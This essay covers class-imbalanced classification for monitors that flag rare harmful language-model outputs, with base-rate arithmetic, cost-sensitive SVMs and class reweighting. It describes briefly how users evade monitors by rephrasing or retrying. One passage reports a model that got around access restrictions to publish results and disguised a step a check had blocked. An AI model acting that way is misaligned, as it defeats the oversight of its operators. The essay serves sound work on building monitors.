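# Class-imbalanced classification for flagging rare harmful model outputs: what carries over to deployment monitoring and what fails

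## Deployment monitors, rare classes and the arithmetic of false alarms

A deployment monitor is a classifier that a company runs on a language model's live traffic to find the few harmful exchanges, where an exchange is one user request and the model's response. The monitor gives each exchange a harm score, and a score above a set threshold triggers an action, such as blocking the response or sending the exchange to a human reviewer. Harmful exchanges are called positives and harmless ones negatives. In ordinary chatbot traffic, negatives can outnumber positives by thousands to one.

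Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call this class imbalance, and they studied it long before chatbots existed. Their tools include classifiers that treat a missed positive as a worse mistake than a false alarm, training procedures that give rare examples extra weight, and ensembles that pool the votes of many classifiers. They have mostly tested these tools on fixed data sets with complete labels. A monitor processes a stream of new traffic in which most exchanges are unlabelled and some users want to evade detection. A tool's usefulness under these conditions depends on which part of the monitor it serves, but the arithmetic of false alarms constrains every part.

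### One exchange, from request to action

The classifier can take several forms. One is a guard model, a language model used to detect violations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of Claude models, either prompted or specially trained for this job, that run in parallel, each looking for one type of violation. Another form is a probe, a small classifier, often linear, that takes as input the internal activations the monitored model already computes as it writes. A probe therefore needs much less compute than a guard model.

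*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built at Anthropic that scores a user's request before the model answers. It then scores the response in batches of tokens (word fragments) as the model produces them, each time together with the request, so the system can stop a response partway through. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for requests and another that saw only responses, but a harmful response can look innocent when read without the request.

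A company can also score exchanges after the fact, which is too late to prevent harm but allows a slower, more thorough search. Anthropic had to do this in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For eleven months, its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, and the setting that disabled blocking had also disabled logging. Anthropic ran a guard model over the roughly 133 million exchanges from that period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors are not ordinary users, so the result is limited evidence about the public, but it illustrates that a monitor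 can flag many transcripts without uncovering a confirmed harm.

The threshold determines how many exchanges the monitor flags. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so improving one without worsening the other requires a better classifier.

Engineers often set the threshold by a third quantity, the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% in a trial on live traffic. The flag rate is useful because engineers can measure it without labels. When almost all traffic is harmless, it nearly equals the false-positive rate, but engineers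 cannot infer recall from it.

The consequences of a false alarm range from a little extra computation to the loss of a customer's account, depending on what the flag triggers. Anthropic says it may add instructions that steer the model's response, stop the response altogether in a narrow set of cases, or warn or close the account. A flag may also pass the exchange to a classifier that is more accurate but needs more computation. Cunningham and colleagues and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, both use this arrangement to save computation. For models that work alone for hours, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

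### What a flag is worth

Suppose 100 of one million exchanges are harmful. The prevalence, or base rate, is the harmful share of traffic, which here is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which would look respectable on most test sets.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
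| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor finds 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and raises 9,999 false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. A reviewer who read every flagged exchange would read about 111 harmless ones for every harmful one.

Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general relation. It is simplest in odds, meaning the number of harmful cases divided by the number of harmless ones:

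odds that a flag is right = (recall ÷ false-positive rate) × odds of harm in the traffic

The formula follows from the table. It divides the number of correct flags (recall times the number of harmful exchanges) by the number of false alarms (the false-positive rate times the number of harmless exchanges). In the example, the odds of harm before any flag are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The ratio of recall to false-positive rate is 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90. That is strong evidence, but it still leaves the odds at 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. Precision equals these odds divided by one plus the odds.

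The formula also shows that large gains in precision have to come from a lower false-positive rate. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. With recall still at 90%, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 8%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise precision to about 47%, with almost as many correct flags as false ones. These figures assume that recall holds as the false-positive rate falls, which moving the threshold alone will not achieve.

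A published flag rate also caps precision. If a monitor flagged 0.05% of the million exchanges, it would raise 500 flags. Even if it caught all 100 harmful exchanges, four in five flags would be false. This calculation does not estimate how Anthropic's system performs, because real traffic may contain more or fewer harmful exchanges than the example.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument for security monitoring. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson first illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

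Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. The prevalence is therefore 20 in a million, a fifth of that in the running example. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall fell to 70% at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system, since large differences in recall hardly change how likely an alarm is to be real.

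Axelsson assumed the intrusion figures and defended them as reasonable, but did not measure them. Axelsson also assumed that an operator who sees mostly false alarms stops responding to them. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, so the paper relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. This assumption applies where a person reads each alarm. If a monitor blocks responses automatically, there is no operator to lose faith, and the 9,999 false alarms instead affect users whose harmless requests the system refuses.

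The monitor is right far more often when it leaves an exchange unflagged than when it flags one, mostly because harmful exchanges are rare. In the example, only 10 of the 989,911 unflagged exchanges are harmful, about 1 in 99,000, and Axelsson found the same pattern for intrusions. But even if a monitor never flagged anything, only 1 in 10,000 unflagged exchanges would be harmful. Finding the ten misses by random sampling would mean reading an enormous number of exchanges.

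### How rare the harms are in real traffic

Two companies have published fairly direct measurements of prevalence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of serious mental distress, and uses the same comparison to a disease that affects one person in 10,000 to explain why these signs are hard to detect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In severe cases, the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information, or the user lets it make moral judgements or a wide range of personal decisions for them. The study gives the rate of severe reality distortion as 0.076%, and Anthropic's summary gives the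 rates for severe distortion of value judgements and actions as rounded fractions.

| Service | What the company counted | Unit | Cases per million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 700 |
| ChatGPT | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 100 |
| ChatGPT | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 1,500 |
| ChatGPT | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 500 |
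| ChatGPT | Possible heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot | Weekly users | 1,500 |
| ChatGPT | Possible heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot | Messages | 300 |
| Claude.ai | Severe potential for reality distortion (about 1 in 1,300) | Conversations | 760 |
| Claude.ai | Severe potential for value-judgement distortion (about 1 in 2,100) | Conversations | about 480 |
| Claude.ai | Severe potential for action distortion (about 1 in 6,000) | Conversations | about 170 |

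Measured prevalence depends as much on the unit counted as on the type of harm. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per weekly user as per message, because a user who sends many messages is counted if only one shows such signs. Its per-message estimate equals the prevalence in the running example. At the Claude.ai rate of 1 in 1,300, a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate as in that example would have a higher precision, about 6.5%, but would still raise more than fourteen false alarms for each correct flag.

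None of these figures exactly measures the prevalence of harmful exchanges. OpenAI counted users in distress, but a distressed message that gets a good answer is a negative for a monitor for harmful responses. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. They also found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. They consider these rates probable lower bounds because people seldom return to report regret.

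The measurements also come from classifiers, so the same arithmetic of false alarms applies to them. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to filter out irrelevant conversations, and it kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated severity, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. But moderate and severe are only one level apart, and moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, at roughly 1 in 245 conversations. If the model had rated one moderate case in twenty as severe, that error alone would account for about 200 of the 760 severe cases per million conversations. The study's confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for this kind of misclassification. OpenAI acknowledges the same weakness and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods change.

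Even a low rate affects many people when usage is high. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Enforcement figures are less useful for this purpose. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, of which 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown material. These figures cover only actions taken on what the company detected, and there is no total of accounts or exchanges to divide them by.

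### Where the positives come from

Some users deliberately try to cause harm. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes groups that abused its models for cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Such users may rephrase a request, split it up or retry until something gets through. The harmful exchanges that occur are then partly the ones the monitor is worst at recognising, an effect called adversarial selection. This effect does not arise when a user seeking harm asks plainly and gives up after a refusal.

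Other users come to harm without looking for it. The Claude.ai study consists of such cases because its filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. The users openly asked what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and mostly accepted the answer. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, so a company that relied on complaints to find harmful exchanges would miss many of these. Anthropic adds that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may overlook a pattern that builds up over many.

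In other cases the model misbehaves unprompted. During internal use at OpenAI, a model built for long autonomous tasks got around restrictions on outside access so that it could publish its results, although its instructions were to share them only internally. Finding such events can take a very large search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage sweep of internal transcripts that marked 9.2 million, about 1.9%, for closer review. A misbehaving model is often pursuing its task carelessly, without regard to any monitor. But OpenAI also saw its model disguise a step that an automated check had blocked. In that episode the model itself was the adversary, and the user had asked for nothing improper.

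### Four assumptions behind the usual tests

Researchers who propose a method for imbalanced data usually train it on one part of a labelled data set and test it on another part. For the result to predict performance in use, four things have to be true:

1. The positives in the training data resemble the positives that the classifier will meet later.
2. Cases of both classes get labels, including the cases that the classifier does not flag.
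3. Whoever sets up the classifier knows the prevalence and the cost of each kind of error.
4. The cases do not change in response to the classifier.

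## Cost-sensitive kernel machines and how they were validated

The support vector machine was a leading classifier before deep learning, and researchers adapted it to rare classes in several ways. Its mathematics is simple enough to show what changing the misclassification costs can and cannot achieve. Its linear form closely resembles the probes that companies now run on language models.

### Margin, slack and kernel

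A support vector machine represents each case as a list of numbers, x, known as features, and computes a score from them:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the weighted sum of the features, and b is a constant. A score above zero puts the case in the positive class. Points that score zero form the boundary, which is a line with two features and a hyperplane with more.

When several boundaries separate the positive and negative training examples, the support vector machine uses the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example on either side. Training fixes the scale of the scores by requiring at least +1 for every positive and at most −1 for every negative. The margin is then 1 ÷ ||w||, where ||w|| is the length of the weight vector w, so a shorter w means a wider margin.

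Classes usually overlap, so the method allows exceptions at a price. An example's slack is the amount by which its score misses the requirement. A positive that scores 0.4 has a slack of 0.6, and one that scores −1 has a slack of 2. Training finds the w and b that

minimise ½||w||² + C × (sum of all slacks)

With a large C, the boundary follows the training examples closely. With a small C, the margin is wider and more examples violate it.

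Sometimes no straight boundary fits well. A kernel, K(x, z), allows a curved one by measuring how similar two cases are. The widely used Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. The score of a new case becomes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where yᵢ is +1 for a positive training example and −1 for a negative one. Each training example pushes the score towards its own class, and pushes harder the more it resembles the new case. Training sets each weight αᵢ between 0 and C. Only examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it can have a weight above zero, and these are the support vectors. Harmless exchanges far from the boundary have no influence on it, however many there are.

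### Why equal costs neglect a rare class

Suppose a monitor for the running example has one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the request names a toxin. The feature appears in 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and in 9,999 harmless ones. The machine could score every exchange −1 and flag nothing, or it could score exchanges with the feature +1 and the rest −1, and flag those with the feature. In either case, every misclassified exchange has a slack of 2.

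| | Flag nothing | Flag exchanges with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Slack on harmful exchanges | 100 × 2 = 200 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Slack on harmless exchanges | 0 | 9,999 × 2 = 19,998 |
| Total at equal costs | 200 | 20,018 |
| Total if slack on harmful exchanges costs 9,999 times as much | 1,999,800 | 219,978 |

With C set to 1, the term ½||w||² adds at most 2 to these totals. When both kinds of error have equal weight, flagging nothing gives a total a hundred times smaller, so the trained machine flags nothing and classifies 99.99% of exchanges correctly.

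The remedy is to give each class its own price:

minimise ½||w||² + C₊ × (sum of slacks on positives) + C₋ × (sum of slacks on negatives)

*Optimizing Cost-Sensitive SVM for Imbalanced Data* (Yan, Xia and Meng, 2017) describes a common rule of thumb that sets C₊/C₋ to the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. In the example, this ratio is 9,999, and flagging incurs a far smaller penalty than flagging nothing, as the last row of the table shows. The solution changes once the ratio passes about 111, the number of harmless exchanges per harmful one among those with the feature.

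In theory, flagging a case when its probability of being positive exceeds C₋ ÷ (C₊ + C₋) minimizes expected cost. With the rule of thumb's cost ratio of 9,999, this threshold is 1 in 10,000, which equals the prevalence. The rule's target is therefore to flag every exchange that is more suspicious than average, which few review teams could handle. A later section derives thresholds from actual costs.

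Akbani, Kwek and Japkowicz explain in *Applying Support Vector Machines to Imbalanced Datasets* (2004) that rarity also puts the boundary in the wrong place. The largest of five random whole numbers between 1 and 100 averages about 84, while the largest of a thousand is almost always 100. Similarly, a large sample of negatives reaches closer to the true boundary than a small sample of positives. A boundary midway between the two samples is therefore too close to the positives, and the machine misses future positives that fall between it and the true boundary.

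Discarding negatives until the classes balance corrects this distance but loses information about the boundary's direction. Akbani and colleagues measured the loss on five data sets that a support vector machine could classify almost perfectly. They removed most positives, retrained, and compared the new boundary's direction with the original's. They then discarded negatives in steps, from 15 per positive down to one. The angle between the two boundaries grew on every data set, from 10 to 26 degrees on one and from 66 to 83 on another. Using unequal costs keeps all the negatives, but the boundary starts to follow the shape of the few positives in the training set. Akbani and colleagues therefore also added synthetic positives to fill the gaps between real ones.

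### When the cost ratio changes nothing

The slack costs C₊ and C₋ affect the boundary only if some examples violate the margin. Suppose a single feature separates the classes, with the nearest negative at 0 and the nearest positive at 4. The widest margin puts the boundary at 2. No example violates this margin, so both slack sums are zero and multiplying one of them by 9,999 has no effect. The boundary stays at 2 for any cost ratio, as long as C₊ and C₋ are both at least 0.125.

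*Cost-sensitive Support Vector Machines* (Masnadi-Shirazi, Vasconcelos and Iranmehr, 2012) identifies this as a basic flaw of unequal slack costs. A very small C brings some slack back, but the paper argues that it also undertrains the machine, which then misclassifies examples it could have classified correctly.

They fix this by changing the loss, the penalty that training assigns to each score. The standard penalty, the hinge loss, is zero for a positive that scores at least 1 and for a negative that scores at most −1, and otherwise rises linearly with the shortfall. The cost-sensitive version keeps the threshold of 1 for positives but relaxes the threshold for negatives to −κ, where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = ⅓ in the example above, the boundary moves from 2 to 1, three times as far from the nearest positive as from the nearest negative. κ is calculated from the cost of a false alarm,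 and they prove that the best possible score under the new loss follows the lowest-cost policy.

Multiplying an ordinary machine's scores by (1 + κ)/2 and adding (1 − κ)/2 keeps a positive's score of +1 at +1 and moves a negative's score of −1 to −κ. On separable data this gives exactly the repaired machine, so the repair amounts to moving the ordinary machine's threshold. On overlapping data the same substitution turns the repaired machine into one with rescaled, unequal slack penalties and a moved threshold, so unequal slack penalties could already produce its ranking of cases. An engineer who sets a monitor's threshold separately therefore gains little from the new loss.

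Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues compared three methods on 21 data sets: an ordinary machine with a moved threshold, unequal slack costs, and their own loss. For imbalanced data, they measured error over the range where the classifier finds at least 90% of positives, so lower scores are better. On a data set called SIAM1, with about 2,000 negatives per positive, the three methods scored 0.76, 0.30 and 0.29. On Covertype, with 211 negatives per positive, they scored 0.034, 0.020 and 0.016. On both data sets, most of the gain came from unequal slack costs, which change the direction of the boundary when classes overlap. The new loss did at least as well as the other two methods in all 18 comparisons on imbalanced data, but it had an extra setting to tune.

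In *Adaptive Feature-Space Conformal Transformation for Imbalanced-Data Learning*, Wu and Chang changed the kernel K(x, z), which measures the similarity between two cases. They multiplied it by D(x) × D(z), where D is a positive function that is larger near the boundary between the classes. If D is 2 for both cases, their similarity quadruples and the distance between them in the kernel's space doubles, so the region near the boundary is magnified. The method adjusts D for the imbalance so that positives near the boundary regain influence over the score. Their later version, kernel boundary alignment, applies the correction directly to the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples.

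Both versions improved predictions in the original experiments. Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues object that changing the kernel assumes a linear machine cannot be made cost-sensitive, and they see no reason why it could not. The objection matters for monitors because changing the kernel makes a linear classifier nonlinear, which gives up the main advantage of a linear probe, that it needs little computation.

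### The oil-spill study

In 1998, Miroslav Kubat, Robert Holte and Stan Matwin published one of the best-known tests of rare-class methods, a study of a system that searches satellite radar images for oil spills. Natural phenomena can look much like oil on radar, so the classifier had to decide which suspicious regions a person should inspect. Machine Learning Mastery's *Develop an Imbalanced Classification Model to Detect Oil Spills* describes a dataset of 937 suspicious regions from nine images, of which 41 were spills and 896 were lookalikes. Image-processing software had reduced each region to 48 numbers.

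Regions from one image share the same weather, sea state and radar settings. If some of them are in the training set and others in the test set, a classifier can score well by recognising the image's peculiarities. The published data are therefore in image order, with a number on each region, so that others can measure performance image by image. The strictest test this allows is to train on eight images and test on the ninth. *SOAK* (2024) generalises this test. For each subset of the data, such as a geographic region, it compares classifiers trained on the same subset, on the other subsets and on all of them. If training on the other subsets gives poor results, the classifier may fail on a new region.

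Later users of the data have not always kept the images separate. Machine Learning Mastery deletes the numbers and randomly splits the regions into ten parts, each with about four spills. Its best basic model scored 0.74 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the parts. In a part with four spills, missing one lowers recall by 25 percentage points.

These scores are geometric means, the measure that Kubat, Holte and Matwin chose:

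geometric mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate))

A classifier that labels every region a lookalike is right 96% of the time on these data but has a geometric mean of zero. Another stated advantage of the measure is that it does not depend on prevalence, which might differ between the training data and later images. The reported geometric mean was about 0.81. If both classes had the same error rate, the classifier would find 33 of the 41 spills and raise about 170 false alarms, for a precision of 16%. At the running example's prevalence, its precision would be about 0.04%.

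The geometric mean does not depend on prevalence, which is a drawback for anyone who has to read the flags. At 90% recall, lowering the false-positive rate of the running example's monitor from 1% to 0.1% raises the geometric mean only from 0.944 to 0.948, but it raises precision from 0.9% to about 8%.

The study's data also show that a high ratio of negatives does not by itself make a problem hard. In *Learning When Negative Examples Abound* (1997), Kubat, Holte and Matwin took two smaller oil-slick sets, with 21 and 24 positives, and retrained three methods, none of them a kernel machine, as they gradually added negatives. On the set with 21 positives, going from 140 to 350 negatives cut a decision tree's geometric mean from 66.5% to 48.2%. On the other set, going from 160 to 400 cut it only from 83.9% to 80.5%.

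The paper's explanation is overlap between the classes. Where positives and negatives mix, extra negatives soon form the majority, and most methods then label the whole region negative. The paper's method, SHRINK, labels a mixed region positive anyway, and its score held steady at about 67% on the first set. When SHRINK was set to maximise average accuracy instead of the geometric mean, it labelled everything negative once negatives outnumbered positives by more than three to one.

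Later oil-spill detectors were tested on larger datasets. *Automatic detection of oil spills in ERS SAR images* reports that a rule-based statistical system correctly classified 94% of slicks and 99% of lookalikes in 84 images. The running example's monitor has similar rates, and almost all of its flags are false alarms. Yang (2025) ran a deep-learning system on a full year of radar images of the southeastern Mediterranean. The system missed 24.0% of slicks, and 23.3% of its detections were false. A full year of images is closer to a monitor's working conditions than a curated set because it includes whatever the satellite recorded.

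### Benchmarks, sensors and their prevalence

Yan and colleagues tested choosing C₊ from the density of clusters in the data instead of guessing a cost ratio. They reported that their method compared well with common cost-sensitive techniques on 16 public benchmarks, which had between 1.8 and 129 negatives per positive.

They also used a month of electromagnetic readings from a coal mine where gas and rock had burst out. Of the 7,989 readings, the 210 from the day before the accident counted as positives, because the aim was to recognise warning signs in time. But all 210 came from one accident, so they amount to a single independent case. The researchers split each data set into five parts and tested on each in turn. Unless the split keeps whole days together, readings from the same day end up in both the training and test data. A high score would then show that the classifier recognises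 that day, which is weak evidence that it would detect the next accident.

| Data set | Positives | All cases | Negatives per positive | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spills | 41 | 937 | 22 | 4.4% |
| Coal mine | 210 | 7,989 | 37 | 2.6% |
| Abalone19 (a benchmark) | about 32 | 4,174 | 129 | 0.8% |
| Covertype | about 2,700 | 581,012 | 211 | 0.5% |
| SIAM1 | about 14 | 28,596 | about 2,000 | 0.05% |
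| Running example | 100 | 1,000,000 | 9,999 | 0.01% |

Researchers knew that real problems could be more imbalanced, and Akbani and colleagues mention applications with nearly 100,000 negatives per positive. But a data set of a few thousand cases cannot reproduce such ratios and still have enough positives for a test. SIAM1 is the closest to the running example, and its 14 or so positives had to be used for both training and testing. Detecting one more or one fewer positive changes measured recall by at least seven percentage points, far more than the difference between the two best methods' scores.

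A benchmark can even reverse which class is rare. In one of the data sets that Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues used, which comes from network intrusion detection, attacks outnumber normal traffic four to one. Axelsson assumed 20 attack records in a million for the same problem.

### Checking the four assumptions

Splitting a data set at random largely guarantees that training positives resemble test positives, because both come from the same pool, but it doesn't guarantee that they resemble positives in next month's traffic. For a monitor, the equivalent of holding out a whole satellite image would be holding out every exchange from one account, or every example of one technique for evading safeguards. If recall falls sharply on such a test, the monitor has probably learned the habits of particular users or the wording of particular prompts.

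The benchmarks also come with a label for every case. Akbani and colleagues point out that such labels can be wrong even in a finished data set, because banks treat a card transaction as valid until someone proves otherwise, so undetected frauds are labelled negative. A company that treats unflagged exchanges as harmless creates the same problem. Cost weighting increases the effect of the opposite error, a harmless exchange labelled harmful. At a cost ratio of 9,999, slack on one such exchange counts as much as equal slack on 9,999 correctly labelled negatives.

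Costs were known in only a few of the tests. In one, a charity had to choose whom to ask for donations, which ranged from $1 to $200, when each letter cost $0.68. The cost-sensitive machine of Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues, adapted to use a separate cost for each person, earned $14,205. The standard machine earned $10,560, the same as writing to everyone. No company has comparable figures for missed harms. The rule of thumb doesn't need them because it sets the cost ratio from the class ratio in the training set, but engineers often collect extra harmful examples for training. If they assemble 10,000 examples of each class, the rule gives a cost ratio of 1, whatever the prevalence in live traffic.

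None of these tests measured how recall changes once the people behind the positive cases start to respond to the classifier. Oil slicks and coal seams do not react to being classified. A ship's crew might time an illegal discharge to avoid a satellite, but they cannot try many versions of a slick until one looks like calm water. People who commit fraud or break into networks do adapt, but a fixed data set records only what they did before the new classifier existed.

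### Linear classifiers on a model's activations

The modern counterpart of a linear support vector machine is a probe on a language model's activations, or a similar classifier on an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. The score is still w·x + b, but x now holds thousands of numbers from inside a model instead of 48 measurements of a dark patch. Probes often use a different loss, but much of the geometry is the same.

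The failure of cost ratios carries over to deployment monitoring, and high dimensions make it more likely. With d features, a hyperplane can separate any d + 1 examples in general position, whatever their labels. A probe on 5,000 activation values can therefore perfectly fit 5,001 such training examples even if their labels are random, so a perfect fit on a training set of this size is no evidence that the probe detects harm. When the fit is perfect and C is large, raising the cost of missed positives also changes nothing. Deep networks that fit their training data perfectly have a similar problem. An engineer can lower C so that slack returns, or move the threshold, but moving the threshold doesn't change how exchanges are ranked.

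Having many negatives should also help in deployment monitoring. Harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, help determine the direction of the decision boundary. A random sample of harmless traffic will contain few of them, so an engineer who discards negatives to balance the classes should keep these exchanges.

The kernel itself carries over less well. A kernel machine with 10,000 support vectors has to compute 10,000 similarities for every new exchange, while a linear probe computes one weighted sum. The number of support vectors also tends to grow with the training set. A nonlinear kernel is less necessary when the language model has already transformed the text into features that let a linear boundary separate the classes.

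Scores from a support vector machine are not probabilities, and Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues note that converting them into probabilities with a strictly increasing function leaves the ranking unchanged. Such a conversion can make a probe's scores easier to interpret, but it cannot help the probe distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones. A probe's features are also less permanent than those of the oil-spill system, because they are the activations of one particular model. After an update to that model, the company has to test the probe again and may have to retrain it.

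## Reweighting and resampling in neural monitors with few harmful examples

Guard models are neural networks, and a linear probe works much like a network's last layer. Engineers usually have far fewer harmful examples than harmless ones to train them on. The two standard responses are reweighting, which makes errors on harmful examples count more in the training loss, and resampling, which changes the class mix of the training data. Both have less predictable effects in a large network than in a small model, and neither adds information about kinds of harm that the examples do not cover.

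### Weighted losses and resampled data

A neural monitor computes a score s for each exchange, known as a logit, and converts it into a probability of harm:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The usual training loss is cross-entropy. Its penalty is −ln p for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Weighted cross-entropy multiplies the penalty on harmful exchanges by a weight w:

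loss = w × (sum of −ln p over positives) + (sum of −ln(1 − p) over negatives)

As with the support vector machine, a common choice for w is the number of negatives per positive, which is 9,999 in the running example.

Focal loss, which computer-vision researchers introduced in 2017 to detect objects in images, sets the weight by difficulty. If q is the probability that the monitor gives to the correct class, the penalty is

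−(1 − q)^γ × ln q

where γ, often 2, controls how steeply the loss discounts easy examples. Suppose a half-trained monitor gives every exchange in the running example a 1% probability of harm. Under cross-entropy, the harmless exchanges contribute about 10,000 to the loss and the harmful ones about 460, so training mostly lowers scores that are already low. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the harmless exchanges contribute about 1 and the harmful ones about 450.

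Logit adjustment adds the log odds of harm in the training data to every score during training, then drops this offset at deployment. In the running example the offset is ln(1 ÷ 9,999), or −9.2. The network therefore learns scores 9.2 higher to fit the same data, and without the offset its scores are as high as if the two classes had been equally common. An engineer can also train normally and add 9.2 to every score afterwards, which with two classes is the same as lowering the threshold by 9.2.

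Undersampling discards randomly chosen negatives until the classes reach a chosen ratio, often one to one. Oversampling repeats randomly chosen positives. Repeating every positive ten times has the same effect on the total loss as setting w to 10, but training proceeds differently because the network updates on small batches. In the running example, only about one in 300 batches of 32 exchanges contains a harmful one. A large w therefore produces rare, large updates, while oversampling spreads the same total weight over many batches.

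SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new positives instead of copying old ones. For each real positive, it finds the nearest neighbours, usually five, among the other positives. It then places a synthetic positive a random fraction of the way from the original to one of these neighbours. For example, if the original is at (2, 4), the neighbour is at (6, 8) and the fraction is 0.25, the synthetic positive is at (3, 5).

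SMOTE needs numerical features, so to apply it to text, engineers have to use embeddings or activations, and a point halfway between two embeddings may not correspond to any text. SMOTE also assumes that neighbouring positives are of the same kind. If one type of harm has only three examples, at least three of the five neighbours used for each example belong to other types, and the synthetic points between them may fall among harmless exchanges.

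### Why class weights fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, a heavier weight on dogs led a network to label more test images as dogs. This effect shrank with each epoch (a pass through the training data). After 1,000 epochs, the weights were no longer clearly related to the share of images labelled as dogs.

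Differently weighted networks also came to label individual images similarly. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which removes some randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, changing the weights appears to have affected the labels no more than rerunning the training did.

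The cause is the one that defeats cost ratios in kernel machines: the network separates its training data perfectly, so there is no trade-off between errors for the weights to settle. A network reaches this state gradually, as the one-feature example from the previous section can show. The nearest negative is at 0 and the nearest positive at 4. Let the score be s = a(x − c), where c is the boundary and a is the steepness. Once both examples are well on the correct side, the cross-entropy penalty on each is almost exactly e to the power of minus the size of its score. The loss is then

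w × e^(−a(4 − c)) + e^(−ac)

and the boundary that minimises it for a given steepness is

c = 2 − (ln w) ÷ (2a)

On separable data, a steeper score always lowers the loss, so the steepness a keeps growing as training continues. With a weight of w = 9,999, the best boundary is at 1.08 when a is 5 and at 1.91 when a is 50. As a grows, the boundary approaches 2, the widest-margin boundary, whatever the weight.

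Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the general version for linear models. On separable data, the weights change how fast training approaches the widest-margin direction but not the direction itself. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ ln(number of steps), so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. When the classes overlap, the weights affect the final solution.

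Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, while practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A guard model fine-tuned for a few epochs will therefore probably retain some effect of the weights. The size of that effect depends on when training stops, and an engineer may have chosen that point for unrelated reasons.

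An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the network's parameters to the loss, also preserves some of the effect. In the formula above, it stops a from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton confirmed this on the photographs, but they object that the effect of a given weight then depends on the penalty, and they know of no principled way to choose the penalty. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect, presumably because it does not limit the size of the parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, restored some of it in one type of network, but they could not establish why.

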